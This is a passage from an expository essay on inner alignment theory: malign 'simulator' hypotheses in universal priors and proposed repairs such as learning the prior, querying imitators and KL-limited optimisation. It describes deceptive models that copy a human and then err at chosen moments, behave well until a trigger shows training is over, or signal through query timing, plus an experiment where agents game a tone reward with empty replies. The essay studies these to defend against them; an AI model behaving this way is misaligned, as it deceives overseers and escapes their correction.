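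Christiano had considered a similar idea but ran into trouble with "giant" universes. A very short program can run all possible programs in parallel. If the prior barely penalizes complex bridge rules, a hypothesis could use this program as its physics and a bridge rule to pick out a particular computation. All of the hypothesis's complexity would then be in the bridge rule, so the prior would barely penalize it.

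Kosoy replied that bridge rules in her prior aren't free, because they don't come from a prior that favours short descriptions. To select one program of n bits, the automaton must contain a particular piece of machinery with about n states. Suppose the whole automaton has m states, with m much larger than n. There are m!/(m−n)! ways to assign the n required states to states of the automaton, which is roughly m^n. With two possible input symbols, those states have 2n table entries, and each entry is right with probability 1/m. The chance that the machinery is there is therefore about

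m^n × m^(−2n) = m^(−n).

Specifying the program through the bridge rule makes the hypothesis far less likely. For a program of 100 bits and an automaton with a million states, the probability is 2^(−1993), compared with about 2^(−100) for drawing the program directly from the universal prior.

The reply deals with the giant universes, but the same count raises a doubt about the repair. If the honest model needs a particular 50-state automaton to find the sensor, and the simulators' channel needs a particular 5-state one, the honest model is still less likely. The allowance makes up the difference only if a great many different automata would work for the honest model. Kosoy's theorem would have to settle whether that is true for a sensor in a sealed room.

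Christiano's broader worry was that the prior has other flaws besides location. The programming language is arbitrary, the anthropic update is missing, and an attacker needs only one remaining gap. Kosoy thought that most gaps can't be exploited, because a bias in the prior tends to raise or lower ε and δ together. Suppose the prior favours worlds built on a grid by 50 bits more than it should. Reasoners who evolved on a grid gain 50 bits, but they will probably share the bias, concentrate on other grid worlds, and neglect ours. This argument works if the reasoners hold the bias as a belief about what exists, but not if they see it as a mistake made by the people they are imitating, because they can then correct for it when they choose their targets.

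### Putting the learner in the world

Kosoy thinks that any robust defence probably requires abandoning the Cartesian design. Taylor had worked through attempts to do this, and each fix led to a new problem.

Taylor starts from the anthropic update, which simulated reasoners can make and the predictor can't. She notes that sufficiently large convolutional neural networks, which could run the Game of Life, have the same weakness. The natural fix is a "naturalised" predictor, which treats itself as a physical object and works out which of the predictors in the universe it might be, given its data. It would then make the update itself, and the reasoners would lose their advantage.

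But a predictor that reasons about which predictors see its data is vulnerable to people who build predictors. Alien civilisations could guess plausible records of the human's answers, build naturalised predictors, and feed them those records followed by bits the aliens choose. Taylor calls this simulation warfare. If the aliens build 1,000 such predictors for each one in a real laboratory, a predictor that counts them all equally assigns the aliens' bits a probability of 99.9%. The attack depends on how many predictors the aliens build and no longer requires an advantage in program length.

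Telling the predictor to ignore simulations as unreal would not stop the aliens, because they would then use real planets. There are many galaxies, and a civilisation could turn some of them into "zoos", planets like those on which life evolves naturally, with nanobots that influence what the human in the room writes. The human, the room and the predictor would all be physical, so a rule against simulations would not exclude them.

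A zoo does differ from a natural Earth in how much its inhabitants can affect, much as simulated oracles differed from real ones in Matolcsi's example. The next fix therefore weights each predictor by the influence of the decisions that depend on it. If there are 1,000 zoos, each with a millionth of the natural Earth's influence, together they get 0.1% of the weight.

This requires a measure of influence, and the measure has to be right before the predictor has learned anything about the universe. Some regions of space matter more than others, for example because people could live there. If the measure overrates a worthless region, the aliens can give their zoos access to it. A millionfold error would make each zoo count as much as the natural Earth, so the 1,000 zoos would again have 99.9% of the total weight. Taylor was pessimistic about getting the measure right, and reports that Christiano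 was too.

Kosoy replied that a learner with the correct utility function needs no hand-written measure, because caring about consequences serves the same purpose. This resembles Christiano's decision-theoretic defence, and it has the same weakness if the learner must infer its utility function from a human. Taylor's last candidate is a limit on computation, which should count against zoos because their large surroundings must also be computed. This is again a penalty on computation time, and it raises the same doubt about fast abstract reasoning.

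In November 2021, Kosoy published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of learners without bridge rules. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the learner plans for the worst distribution in the set. A hypothesis can therefore describe the parts of the world that the learner is able to model and leave the rest unspecified. This helps with realizability, since no learner can hold an exact model of a universe that contains it.

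In the physicalist part, a hypothesis describes a world instead of a stream of observations. A single mathematical definition, shared by all hypotheses, determines which programs that world runs and with what results. The learner knows its own program and can ask what follows if a world runs it. No hypothesis has to specify the learner's location, so the simulators can't gain an advantage by specifying it more briefly. Letting hypotheses use the source code relies on the same idea, but here the theory supplies the definition of "running".

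Infra-Bayesian physicalism doesn't solve the problem of Taylor's zoos. A copied laboratory runs the learner's program just as the original does, and how much the copies count depends on what the learner values. Kosoy left a formal analysis of the simulators' argument for future work, and it doesn't seem to have appeared. Before publishing the physicalist theory, she said that fully specifying the correct prior would be most of the way to building artificial general intelligence. An online review from February 2023 was, according to its title, mostly critical of infra-Bayesianism. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a mathematical framework that removes the bridge rule, but nobody appears to have built a capable learner on it.

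### Hiding the machine

The simulators save bits by concentrating on people whose universal machine suits them, so people could try to hide which machine they use. Xu suggests using very precise historical data to choose it. The people outside the sealed room might list many universal machines and use a detailed record of past events to pick one. To learn which prior they were using, a civilisation would have to simulate that history exactly. If it can't, it has no reason to expect that its own world has a short description on their machine, and it may spend its effort on somebody else.

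By Xu's figures, simulators save 20 to 30 bits by suiting the machine. Without this saving, their lead on the Game of Life guess would fall from 194 bits to 169, so the repair does little unless it also makes them lose interest. Xu names two assumptions behind the repair.

One assumption is that simulating a precise history is hard, which may not be true in every universe. In the sealed room, any civilisation that simulates the laboratory well enough to reproduce the recorded bits can probably also read the historical data. A civilisation that can't reproduce the bits is ruled out whichever machine the people use. The hidden machine therefore adds protection only if the history that selects it is harder to reconstruct than the record. It adds none against physical replicas, because a replica planet contains a copy of the history and its inhabitants would pick the same machine.

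Xu also assumes that the simulating civilisations can't coordinate. Suppose there are 1,024 machines on the list, and each gives a different simple world a short program. To each civilisation, the sealed room is worth 1,024 times less than it would be if they knew which machine would be chosen, so each might ignore it. But if all 1,024 broadcast the human's data anyway, one of them will have a short program on whichever machine is chosen. They can't communicate, so each would have to work out by reasoning alone that the others will broadcast too, in return for similar help elsewhere. Xu thinks this may be possible.

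### Learning the prior from people

Christiano prefers to repair the prior itself. He thinks the simulators win because they reason with a better prior than the one people wrote down, and that they could not improve on a learner with the right prior. In the earlier invented example, a reasoner led the direct models by 700 bits. Changing the prior to make the direct models 2^800 times more probable would put the direct models 100 bits ahead.

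He proposed to obtain the better prior from human judgement, an idea he called learning the prior. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) explains the scheme. There is a set D of questions with known answers, and a set D* of questions of a different kind, where a neural network trained on D might generalise in ways nobody wants. People look for a body of background notes, Z, that captures what D has to teach. A person can do two things with a candidate Z: judge how plausible it is before seeing any data, and predict the answer y to a question x on the assumption that Z is true. The best Z is the one that maximises

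log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

summed over the questions in D. A person equipped with this Z then answers a random sample of the questions in D*, and a neural network learns to imitate those answers on the rest. The network only has to fill in between examples of the same kind. The step from D to D* goes through the person.

In the sealed room, D could be the million small answers and D* a set of larger questions to the same human. One candidate Z might describe her habits, such as distrusting untested software and changing her mind when she is tired. Another might add that her answers come from beings in a different universe who will eventually start to lie. Both fit the record equally well. If the judges consider the second candidate 2^160 times less plausible, it gets 2^160 times less weight. The ratio no longer depends on how many bits it takes to describe a simple universe or on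 the choice of machine.

The scheme works only if people can read Z and judge it. Notes that a person can read in a few hours won't match a neural network trained on billions of examples, so Christiano first imagined a Z the size of a library or larger, which another model would present to the judges in small pieces. About a year later, he instead thought Z would have to reflect the structure of the untrusted network. Geoffrey Irving, another alignment researcher, wrote in April 2022 that Z would probably end up being a network's weights. Nobody can look at billions of weights and say how plausible they are. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that the scheme may then reduce to interpretability research, which tries to extract what a trained network has learned. Beth Barnes, who explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, calls it more of a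 research proposal than an algorithm, and said in 2021 that nobody had a version that seemed likely to work.

The scheme is also circular, because the networks that search for Z and imitate the judges have the prior it is meant to replace. A hostile reasoner inside one of them could influence the result. Random sampling keeps answers good on average but can miss rare failures. Suppose a network has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a disastrous answer each time. If people check 100,000 answers and the network then gives a million more, it has a 90% chance of passing every check and a 63% chance of giving at least one disastrous answer afterwards. Christiano accepts that this problem remains and would need a separate solution, such as training the network on inputs designed to make it fail.

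### Noticing what the attacker notices

Learning the prior is part of a more general aim, which is to build a learner that keeps up with any reasoner inside its own hypotheses. Christiano prefers this to Kosoy's attempt to write down the right prior, because he finds it frightening to rely on listing every flaw in advance. If a simulated reasoner makes the anthropic update, for instance, the learner should make it too, and give more weight to the possibility that it faces an important decision. He adds that a learner that can't keep up with its own hypotheses has other problems anyway.

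Nobody knows how to write such a learner. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano pointed out that the hostile reasoner has an easier job than the learner. The reasoner considers a short list of possibilities, perhaps deduced from general properties of the hypotheses, while the learner has to keep a distribution broad enough to contain everything. Kosoy answered that the learner doesn't need to find every hypothesis, only the true one. She hoped for a principle of transitivity, under which a learner that finds one hypothesis also finds any other hypothesis that the first has found. A simulator hypothesis has to predict the human to survive, so the reasoners inside it must have something close to the honest model. She didn't know how to prove the principle but thought it plausible.

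Suppose the principle held, and following up a hypothesis inside another one took 20 bits. The honest model would then be at most 20 bits behind the simulators, even if its shortest direct description were thousands of bits longer than theirs. The simulators' advantage of up to a million to one would still let them dictate the answer from the sealed room, but two deliberate errors, followed by corrections, would be enough to eliminate that advantage.

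## Asking the human when the hypotheses disagree

Simulators with a million times the honest model's weight can determine the predictor's answer only because the predictor favors the hypotheses with the most weight. The honest model still gives the correct answer, so the hypotheses disagree whenever the simulators deliberately give a wrong one, and the learner can respond to the disagreement by querying the human. This repair changes how the learner uses the posterior but leaves the prior, including its hostile hypotheses, unchanged.

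In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Abram Demski calls the general idea the consensus algorithm. The learner collects a set of hypotheses, such as the 100 with the most weight, and gives an answer only when they all agree. When they disagree, it queries the human and drops the hypotheses that were wrong. If at least one of the 100 is honest and as accurate as the rest, the simulators can't make the learner give a wrong answer. They can only agree with the right answer or delay it by disagreeing, which triggers a query.

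### A learner that acts only on agreement

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm with proofs. Their learner imitates a human by choosing actions one after another, and the human can take over at any step. Earlier theorems about imitation covered only tasks that restart after each attempt, but in this setting nothing resets, so one bad action can change everything that follows.

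The learner starts with a list of models of the human, which may be infinitely long. Each model has a prior weight and gives probabilities for the human's next action, based on everything that has happened so far. At each step, the learner does the following:

1. It computes every model's posterior weight from the probabilities that the model gave to the human's own past actions. Actions that the learner chose itself don't count as evidence.
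2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. The designers choose α, a number between 0 and 1. At most 1/α models can pass this test.
3. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept model gives, and takes the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it queries the human, carries out the human's choice and records it as evidence.

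Suppose the learner has kept three models of a human who approves or rejects plans, and one of them contains simulators.

| | Ordinary plan: approve / reject | Plan the simulators want to block: approve / reject |
|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 90% / 10% | 90% / 10% |
| Slightly inaccurate model | 85% / 15% | 85% / 15% |
| Simulator hypothesis | 90% / 10% | 1% / 99% |
| Learner decides by itself | 85% / 10% | 1% / 10% |
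| Learner queries the human | 5% | 89% |

On the second plan, an ordinary predictor with nearly all its weight on the simulators would reject with about 99% probability. This learner rejects by itself 10% of the time. It queries the human 89% of the time, and the human rejects in a tenth of those cases, so the total rejection rate is 18.9%. The query also gives the learner a label that the simulators predicted incorrectly.

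### What the theorems guarantee

All the theorems assume a finite set of possible actions and realizability, meaning that the true model of the human is on the list with some prior weight w. They don't restrict the environment, and the human's behaviour may be random and change over time.

The first theorem limits how often the learner queries. Let θ be the query probability at a given step and A the number of possible actions. Over an infinite run, the expected sum of θ³ is at most

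s = A α^(−3) (24/w + 12).

This limit permits infinitely many queries as long as they become rarer. If θ fell as one over the square root of the step number, the sum of the cubes would stay below 3, but the learner would still query about 2,000 times in the first million steps. The cube appears because the proof limits the squared disagreement only on labels the learner receives, and it receives a label only when it queries, which happens with probability θ.

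By the second theorem, the true model stays among the kept models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. This is because, in Bayesian learning, one divided by the true model's posterior weight never rises on average. Such a quantity has at most a 1% chance of ever growing a hundredfold. So if α is a hundredth of w, the true model has at most a 1% chance of ever dropping out.

The other results hold only while the true model stays among those the learner considers, and they are useful only if α is smaller than w. One of them shows that the learner's own action probabilities converge to the human's, with the expected sum of the cubed differences at most s / (1 − α/w).

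The main result concerns events the human would be unlikely to bring about. It also assumes what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, meaning that neither the human nor the environment reacts to whether the learner or the human chose an action. While the true model is among those kept, the learner never gives an action a higher probability than the human does. Queries can add at most θ times the human's probability, so an action's total probability is at most (1 + θ) times the human's. In the table, that was 1.89 times 10%. These factors multiply over a run, so if the query probabilities along a run add up to 3, that run is at most about 20 times as likely as it would be under the human.

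The theorem has to allow for events during which the learner queries unusually often, which makes it much weaker. Let p be the probability that an event happens within t steps if the human always acts, and let q be the probability that it happens under the learner while the true model stays in. The proof shows that

q × exp(−t^(2/3) (s/q)^(1/3)) ≤ p.

If p is zero, q is also zero. For other events, q shrinks as p shrinks, but extremely slowly. With two actions, w at 0.1 and α at 0.001, s is about 5 × 10^11. Over 1,000 steps, the theorem guarantees that q is below 1 only if p is below roughly 10^(−346,000). In practice, the theorem protects only against things the human would never do.

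The learner may do much better than its guarantees. Cohen and colleagues tried it on a toy problem in which an employee of a travel agency recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each recommendation she decides on four yes-or-no features, such as whether the place needs a Michelin star. Her probability of saying yes is fixed at 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for each client and feature, so there are 3^12, or about 530,000, possible models of her. The experiment had 20 runs of 32,768 steps, and about three in eight steps brought a request. The learner queried her 487 times per run on average, and no client quit over unsuitable recommendations. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit for this case is about 2 × 10^50. But none of the models was hostile, so the experiment didn't test whether querying stops a deliberate error.

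Cohen and his co-authors name two main weaknesses in their results. The results assume realizability, which often won't hold for a real person. The designers also have to choose α without knowing w, and the paper gives no general advice on estimating w.

In a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the paper, Koen Holtman worked through what happens if α is too large. His example has 10^10 equally probable models, of which one is true and the rest copy the human until the human is distracted. With α at 10^(−4), the learner keeps 10,000 models, and the true one has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. Once the human is distracted, the hostile models agree on an action that kills the human. The learner records the lack of reply to later queries as a decision to do nothing, and it gradually drops every model that predicted anything else.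 Holtman observes that, read literally, the convergence result would then mean that the human had always intended to die. With α at 10^(−11), the learner would keep all the models, and the true one would trigger a query in time.

### Kosoy's rule for two answers

In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy sketched a simpler rule for questions with two possible answers. She assumed that every hypothesis predicts a definite answer, so the human can't be erratic, and made four further assumptions:

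- The honest model has a prior weight of at least δ, and the designers know δ. The learner can therefore discard every lighter hypothesis at the start.
- The hostile hypotheses together have a prior weight of at most ε, and the designers know ε.
- A predictor that used only harmless hypotheses would be safe.
- Querying the human in place of a safe answer never makes things worse.

For each answer, the learner adds up the prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict it. It gives an answer if that answer's weight exceeds the other's by more than ε, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts the other. Otherwise, it asks the human. The hostile hypotheses alone can't produce a lead of more than ε, so the harmless ones would have picked the same answer without them.

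Kosoy's estimate of the number of queries is of order

log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

Suppose ε is 2^(−20) and δ is 2^(−23), so that the simulators have up to eight times the honest model's weight. At first, the learner queries only when the two answers have almost equal weight behind them, so each reply from the human eliminates about half of the remaining weight. After about 20 queries, the surviving hypotheses have a total weight of about ε. From then on, neither answer can lead by more than ε, so a single dissenting hypothesis causes a query. But each hypothesis weighs at least δ, so only about eight are left, and each query eliminates at least one. The total is about 28 queries, although this estimate ignores constant factors and the worst case could be somewhat higher.

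If the honest model outweighs all the simulators together, ε is smaller than δ, and the first step discards every simulator hypothesis. If the simulators outweigh the honest model by a factor of 2^20, the second phase takes about a million queries. A person answering one a minute for eight hours a day would need about six years. The size of this ratio is disputed, and Christiano takes 2^100 seriously. At that ratio, the second phase could take about 10^30 queries. Answering a billion queries a second would still take nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

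The number of queries the learner makes depends on its designers' estimates of ε and δ. If they overestimate δ, the learner may discard the honest model at the start, and if they underestimate ε, the simulators can change an answer. Cautious designers will therefore assume a larger ratio of ε to δ than the true one, which leads to more queries.

Kosoy also doubted her assumption about harmless hypotheses, because a series of actions can be dangerous even if each comes from a different harmless hypothesis. She suggested assuming instead that any dangerous strategy takes a lot of code to describe, even given a model of the human.

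### Simulators that err one at a time

The term ε/δ comes from a case that Christiano constructed. There are N equally probable hypotheses about a human, and one is right. People face N decisions, any of which could end in catastrophe. On one of them, all the bad hypotheses predict the same catastrophic answer. On every other decision, one bad hypothesis rejects the right answer and the rest predict it. So on every decision, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. That hypothesis is wrong on all but one decision, but the learner doesn't know which one, so it has to query the human every time.

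The honest model's prior weight in this case is 1/N, so the number of queries is one divided by that weight. Christiano thought the real weight is probably below 2^(−10^14), about the weight that a direct description of every synapse in a brain would get. At that weight, the human would have to answer more than 2^(10^14) questions, which is impossible.

Cohen agreed that the worst case is this bad, but he found it preposterous as a picture of real learning. If the learner's first observation is a paragraph of text, at least half of the models that outweigh the truth will have predicted a different paragraph. As long as observations keep ruling out models at this rate, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the prior weight. The rate may drop once the remaining models all predict the human well and differ only in when they make deliberate errors. Cohen thought that by then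 the honest model's share would depend on the weight ratio, and the figure of 10^14 bits would no longer matter. But if each yes-or-no answer only halved the weight, a logarithm of 10^14 would mean up to 10^14 answers. The learner would have to get most of that information from existing records, such as text the person has written.

In the second phase, the number of queries depends on when the simulators make their errors. If they all err on the same label, a single query eliminates them, however much weight they have. Cohen expected many of them to choose the same few valuable moments. A simulated civilisation that errs alone triggers a query and is eliminated without gaining anything, while the human's wasted time benefits only civilisations with other goals. He compared such a civilisation to soldiers in the front line who die so that those behind them can win, and he expected few civilisations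 to volunteer.

Christiano thought that competent simulators would avoid moments that many others would choose, because the learner would be sure to query then. Suppose there are a billion simulators, and people will answer at most a billion queries. If the learner left any of the billion best opportunities unguarded, one of the simulators would take it, so the people should expect to lose at least as much as the billionth-best opportunity is worth. Cohen answered that the learner queries whenever a kept model differs from the honest one, rather than deciding in advance which moments to guard. As long as the honest model is kept, the simulators would therefore find no unguarded moment unless the people lost patience and raised α.

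Evan Hubinger suggested that the hostile models might cooperate by copying the human perfectly until the honest model drops out of the kept set, and then err together. But hypotheses that predict equally well keep their relative weights, so copying the human doesn't push the honest model out. Cohen replied that the honest model never drops out if α is low enough, and that if α is too high, it drops out early whether or not the others cooperate.

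The number of hostile hypotheses depends on how much shorter they are than the honest one. Christiano pointed out that if the shortest hostile program is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, there should be around 2^100 hostile programs shorter than the honest one, because one can pad the shortest with extra bits. Some of that padding could make the programs err at different times, in which case a large difference in length would produce the many separate attackers that the worst case requires.

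### When the human is erratic

Kosoy's count assumes a human who would always give the same answer in the same situation. With an erratic human, the simulators can make errors too small to notice. Suppose a person approves borderline plans half the time, and a simulator hypothesis puts the probability at 51%. If Cohen's learner keeps both models, it queries on only 1% of such plans. Cutting the simulators' relative weight by a factor of 1,000 takes about 35,000 labels, so the learner has to go through about 3.5 million plans. Until then, it approves 50.5% of the plans instead of 50%, and the simulators can spread this small shift over many decisions.

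Christiano expects the number of queries in such cases to grow with the square of the ratio.

| Weight ratio ε/δ | Second-phase queries, consistent human | Christiano's estimate, erratic human |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 64 |
| 2^20 | about 10^6 | about 10^12 |
| 2^100 | about 10^30 | about 10^60 |

Kosoy thought the extension to erratic humans was mostly a technical matter. Cohen was less sure, because a learner that makes only definite predictions is either wrong or not, while probabilities can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum.

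Christiano also asked how many queries it would take to keep the probability of a catastrophe within a small margin of the human's own, say 1% above it. He suspected that the number must grow at least in proportion to one over the margin. Cohen thought that his method could achieve such a margin but hadn't proved it. His closest result had a constant factor of around 40 and got worse as the honest model's prior weight fell. He was 75% confident that the problem was in the proof, not the algorithm.

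### When waiting is dangerous

Querying helps only if the human can answer and nothing goes wrong in the meantime. In the sealed room case, the learner would write the answer up to the first point where a simulator hypothesis and the honest model disagree, then stop and wait for the human to come out. The people would be safe from the false text, but they would still have to wait the full year. Querying is impossible if nobody will ever supply the answer, as with a goal taken from centuries of simulated reflection.

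Simulators who can't get a wrong answer through can still choose when to cause a disagreement. Christiano worried that many AI systems built this way might all stop at once. If such systems ran much of the economy, a halt could do as much damage as a wrong answer. Kosoy replied that people could begin with a single AI project, rather than trillions of robots under human supervision, and that this project would work out a better way to organise the world than people can now. Starting with one project makes the problem smaller at first, but that project would still need time to stop and ask.

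Demski raised a related worry about a human supervising a self-driving car. If the learner hands over control while the human is sipping a drink, the car may crash. Cohen suggested warning the human a few steps ahead and starting the query only once they are paying attention. He added that surprise handovers give the simulators no advantage over an honest model, because if the human would crash after a sudden handover, a model imitating that human would crash too.

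Demski also thought hostile reasoners could use the query itself to send a message, which he considered a nearly decisive objection to the method. Cohen estimated that choosing one step out of a million for the query conveys about 20 bits, and the hypothesis that chose it is eliminated immediately. He doubted that 20 bits could cause a catastrophe, and proposed adding occasional random queries to obscure the signal. Kosoy noted that running a hypothesis might cause harm through physical side effects, whatever the hypothesis predicts, and that the method doesn't address this danger. The best defence she knew of was to run hypotheses on encrypted data.

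### Optimising a reward close to an imitator

After training a language model by imitation, developers usually train it further to earn a reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, examined whether that penalty keeps a system safe if the original model is a Bayesian imitator of people the developers trust. The penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence an observer would expect to collect that the actions came from the optimised system and not the imitator.

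One difficulty is that the penalty measures distance from the imitator, not from the people. Suppose the people would never press a certain button. The imitator can't rule out a press, so it gives the button a probability of 0.5%. A system that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, yet it presses the button about once in every 200 actions, and its divergence from the people is infinite.

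The main theorem shows that an optimiser can turn such small probabilities into near-certainties. Every program in the imitator's prior has a slightly longer counterpart that behaves identically until some event first happens, then pursues the reward as well as possible. The extra length is the number of bits needed to describe the event, the reward and the search for a good plan, plus a term that depends on the imitator's prediction of the history so far. The human data fit both programs equally well because the event has never happened. If the extra length is 20 bits, at least about a millionth of the imitator's weight stays on programs that switch.

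A predictor that gives the switching programs a weight of one in a million would follow them about once in a million times, so a switch written into a program's code poses little danger to someone who only wants predictions. An optimiser allowed to diverge from the predictor by 20 bits can follow the switching programs every time, because the switch uses up those bits only once and the actions that follow need almost none. So even if the simulators turn out to have negligible weight, a Bayesian imitator of perfectly safe people is a poor restraint on a capable optimiser.

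More data on the people doesn't help much, because the optimiser needs an event that is both unprecedented and simple to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. To illustrate this slow growth, they compare the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest one from your second month of life. Developers of self-driving cars have the same problem, since new road conditions keep turning up however many miles they record.

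Nobody can build the ideal imitator in the theorem, so the same researchers ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral played the student. A second model scored how positive the tone of each student reply was, and the agent earned more reward for higher scores. The researchers gave the agent a fixed divergence budget of either 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits) for the whole conversation.

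The agents learned to send empty replies. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and receives half the maximum reward, and once the teacher had repeatedly said nothing, Mixtral was likely to continue the pattern. The agents used most of their budget on the first few empty replies and very little on later ones. With 20 nats, they also switched to single line spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, rated the unmodified model's teaching better in about 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agents and 85% with the 10-nat agents.

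A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The researchers doubted that the teacher keeps answering with silence in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations, so the agents had probably diverged more from human behavior than from Mixtral's. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of silent replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. Developers who limit the divergence per word may therefore get less protection than they expect.

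The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an optimiser can easily push a predictive model into a simple pattern that people rarely follow. But the silent agents were not dangerous, and the researchers acknowledge that their systems were too weak to show the full predicted failure. The experiment also did not test whether Mixtral gives any weight to simulators.

The querying imitator is recommended as the reference point because it never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted people do, provided the true model is among those kept. Any system within a given divergence of the imitator is therefore within the same divergence of the people. A system with a finite divergence budget will never do something the people would never do. The optimiser must sometimes decline to act, ideally by querying a human. The restriction also rules out strategies that no human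 would use, so it may reduce the benefit of having a system more capable than people.

### Running many hypotheses at once

In 2024, Cohen and his co-authors had no practical way to approximate the querying imitator, and they knew of no leading language model trained on this principle. Limiting the running time of programs makes the original algorithm computable, but the algorithm must still compare a vast number of them. Christiano pointed out that training a neural network resembles a search for the single most probable hypothesis, and he expects efficient systems to run only one hypothesis most of the time. Checking that hypothesis against enough others to include the honest model could multiply the computation needed for every answer by the weight ratio.

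The obvious approximation is to train many networks and query the human when they disagree. Demski objected that 100 networks take 100 times as much compute to train and run, and that even 100 might not include an honest one. Networks trained the same way tend to resemble one another, so they may all have the same flaw. Hubinger cited evidence that larger networks resemble one another more. Cohen and his co-authors share the concern. They consider an ensemble a possible first step, but hesitate to endorse one where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong case that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

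Demski also doubted that any one honest model would stay near the top. Suppose the learner is imitating Sally, whose opinions about flowers and butter nobody could guess from the rest of her behaviour. One honest model is right about flowers, and a hostile one is right about butter. If butter becomes important to Sally for a while, the honest model may drop out before it can adapt. Cohen replied that there should also be an honest model that is right about butter, so the outcome still depends on the relative weight of honest and hostile models. This reply works for an ideal learner that considers every model. A practical learner that generates only a few may not produce that honest model, and Cohen acknowledged that he had no method that reliably does.

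Kosoy proposed training a single network to decide when to query the human. It would train on artificial worlds drawn from a simplicity prior with limits on computation, receiving a small reward for accurate probabilities, a penalty for overconfident ones and nothing for a query. She argued that if a hostile reasoner inside a network can tell that its prediction is false, the network already contains the knowledge needed to abstain, so a training method powerful enough to produce the reasoner should also be able to produce a predictor that abstains. Testing the trained network in n artificial worlds would reduce its chance of failure in the real world to about 1/n.

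Hubinger doubted that a network trained only on artificial worlds could compete with one that has read text from ours. But a hostile network could also use real text to recognize that training was over. It could behave well until it reads, for example, that somebody has factored a particular number too large for anyone to factor today, and nobody could stage that event in a test. Kosoy answered that under realizability the real world is one more draw from the same prior, so the network couldn't tell it apart from a training world. Hubinger seriously questioned whether realizability would hold for any system people would want to use.
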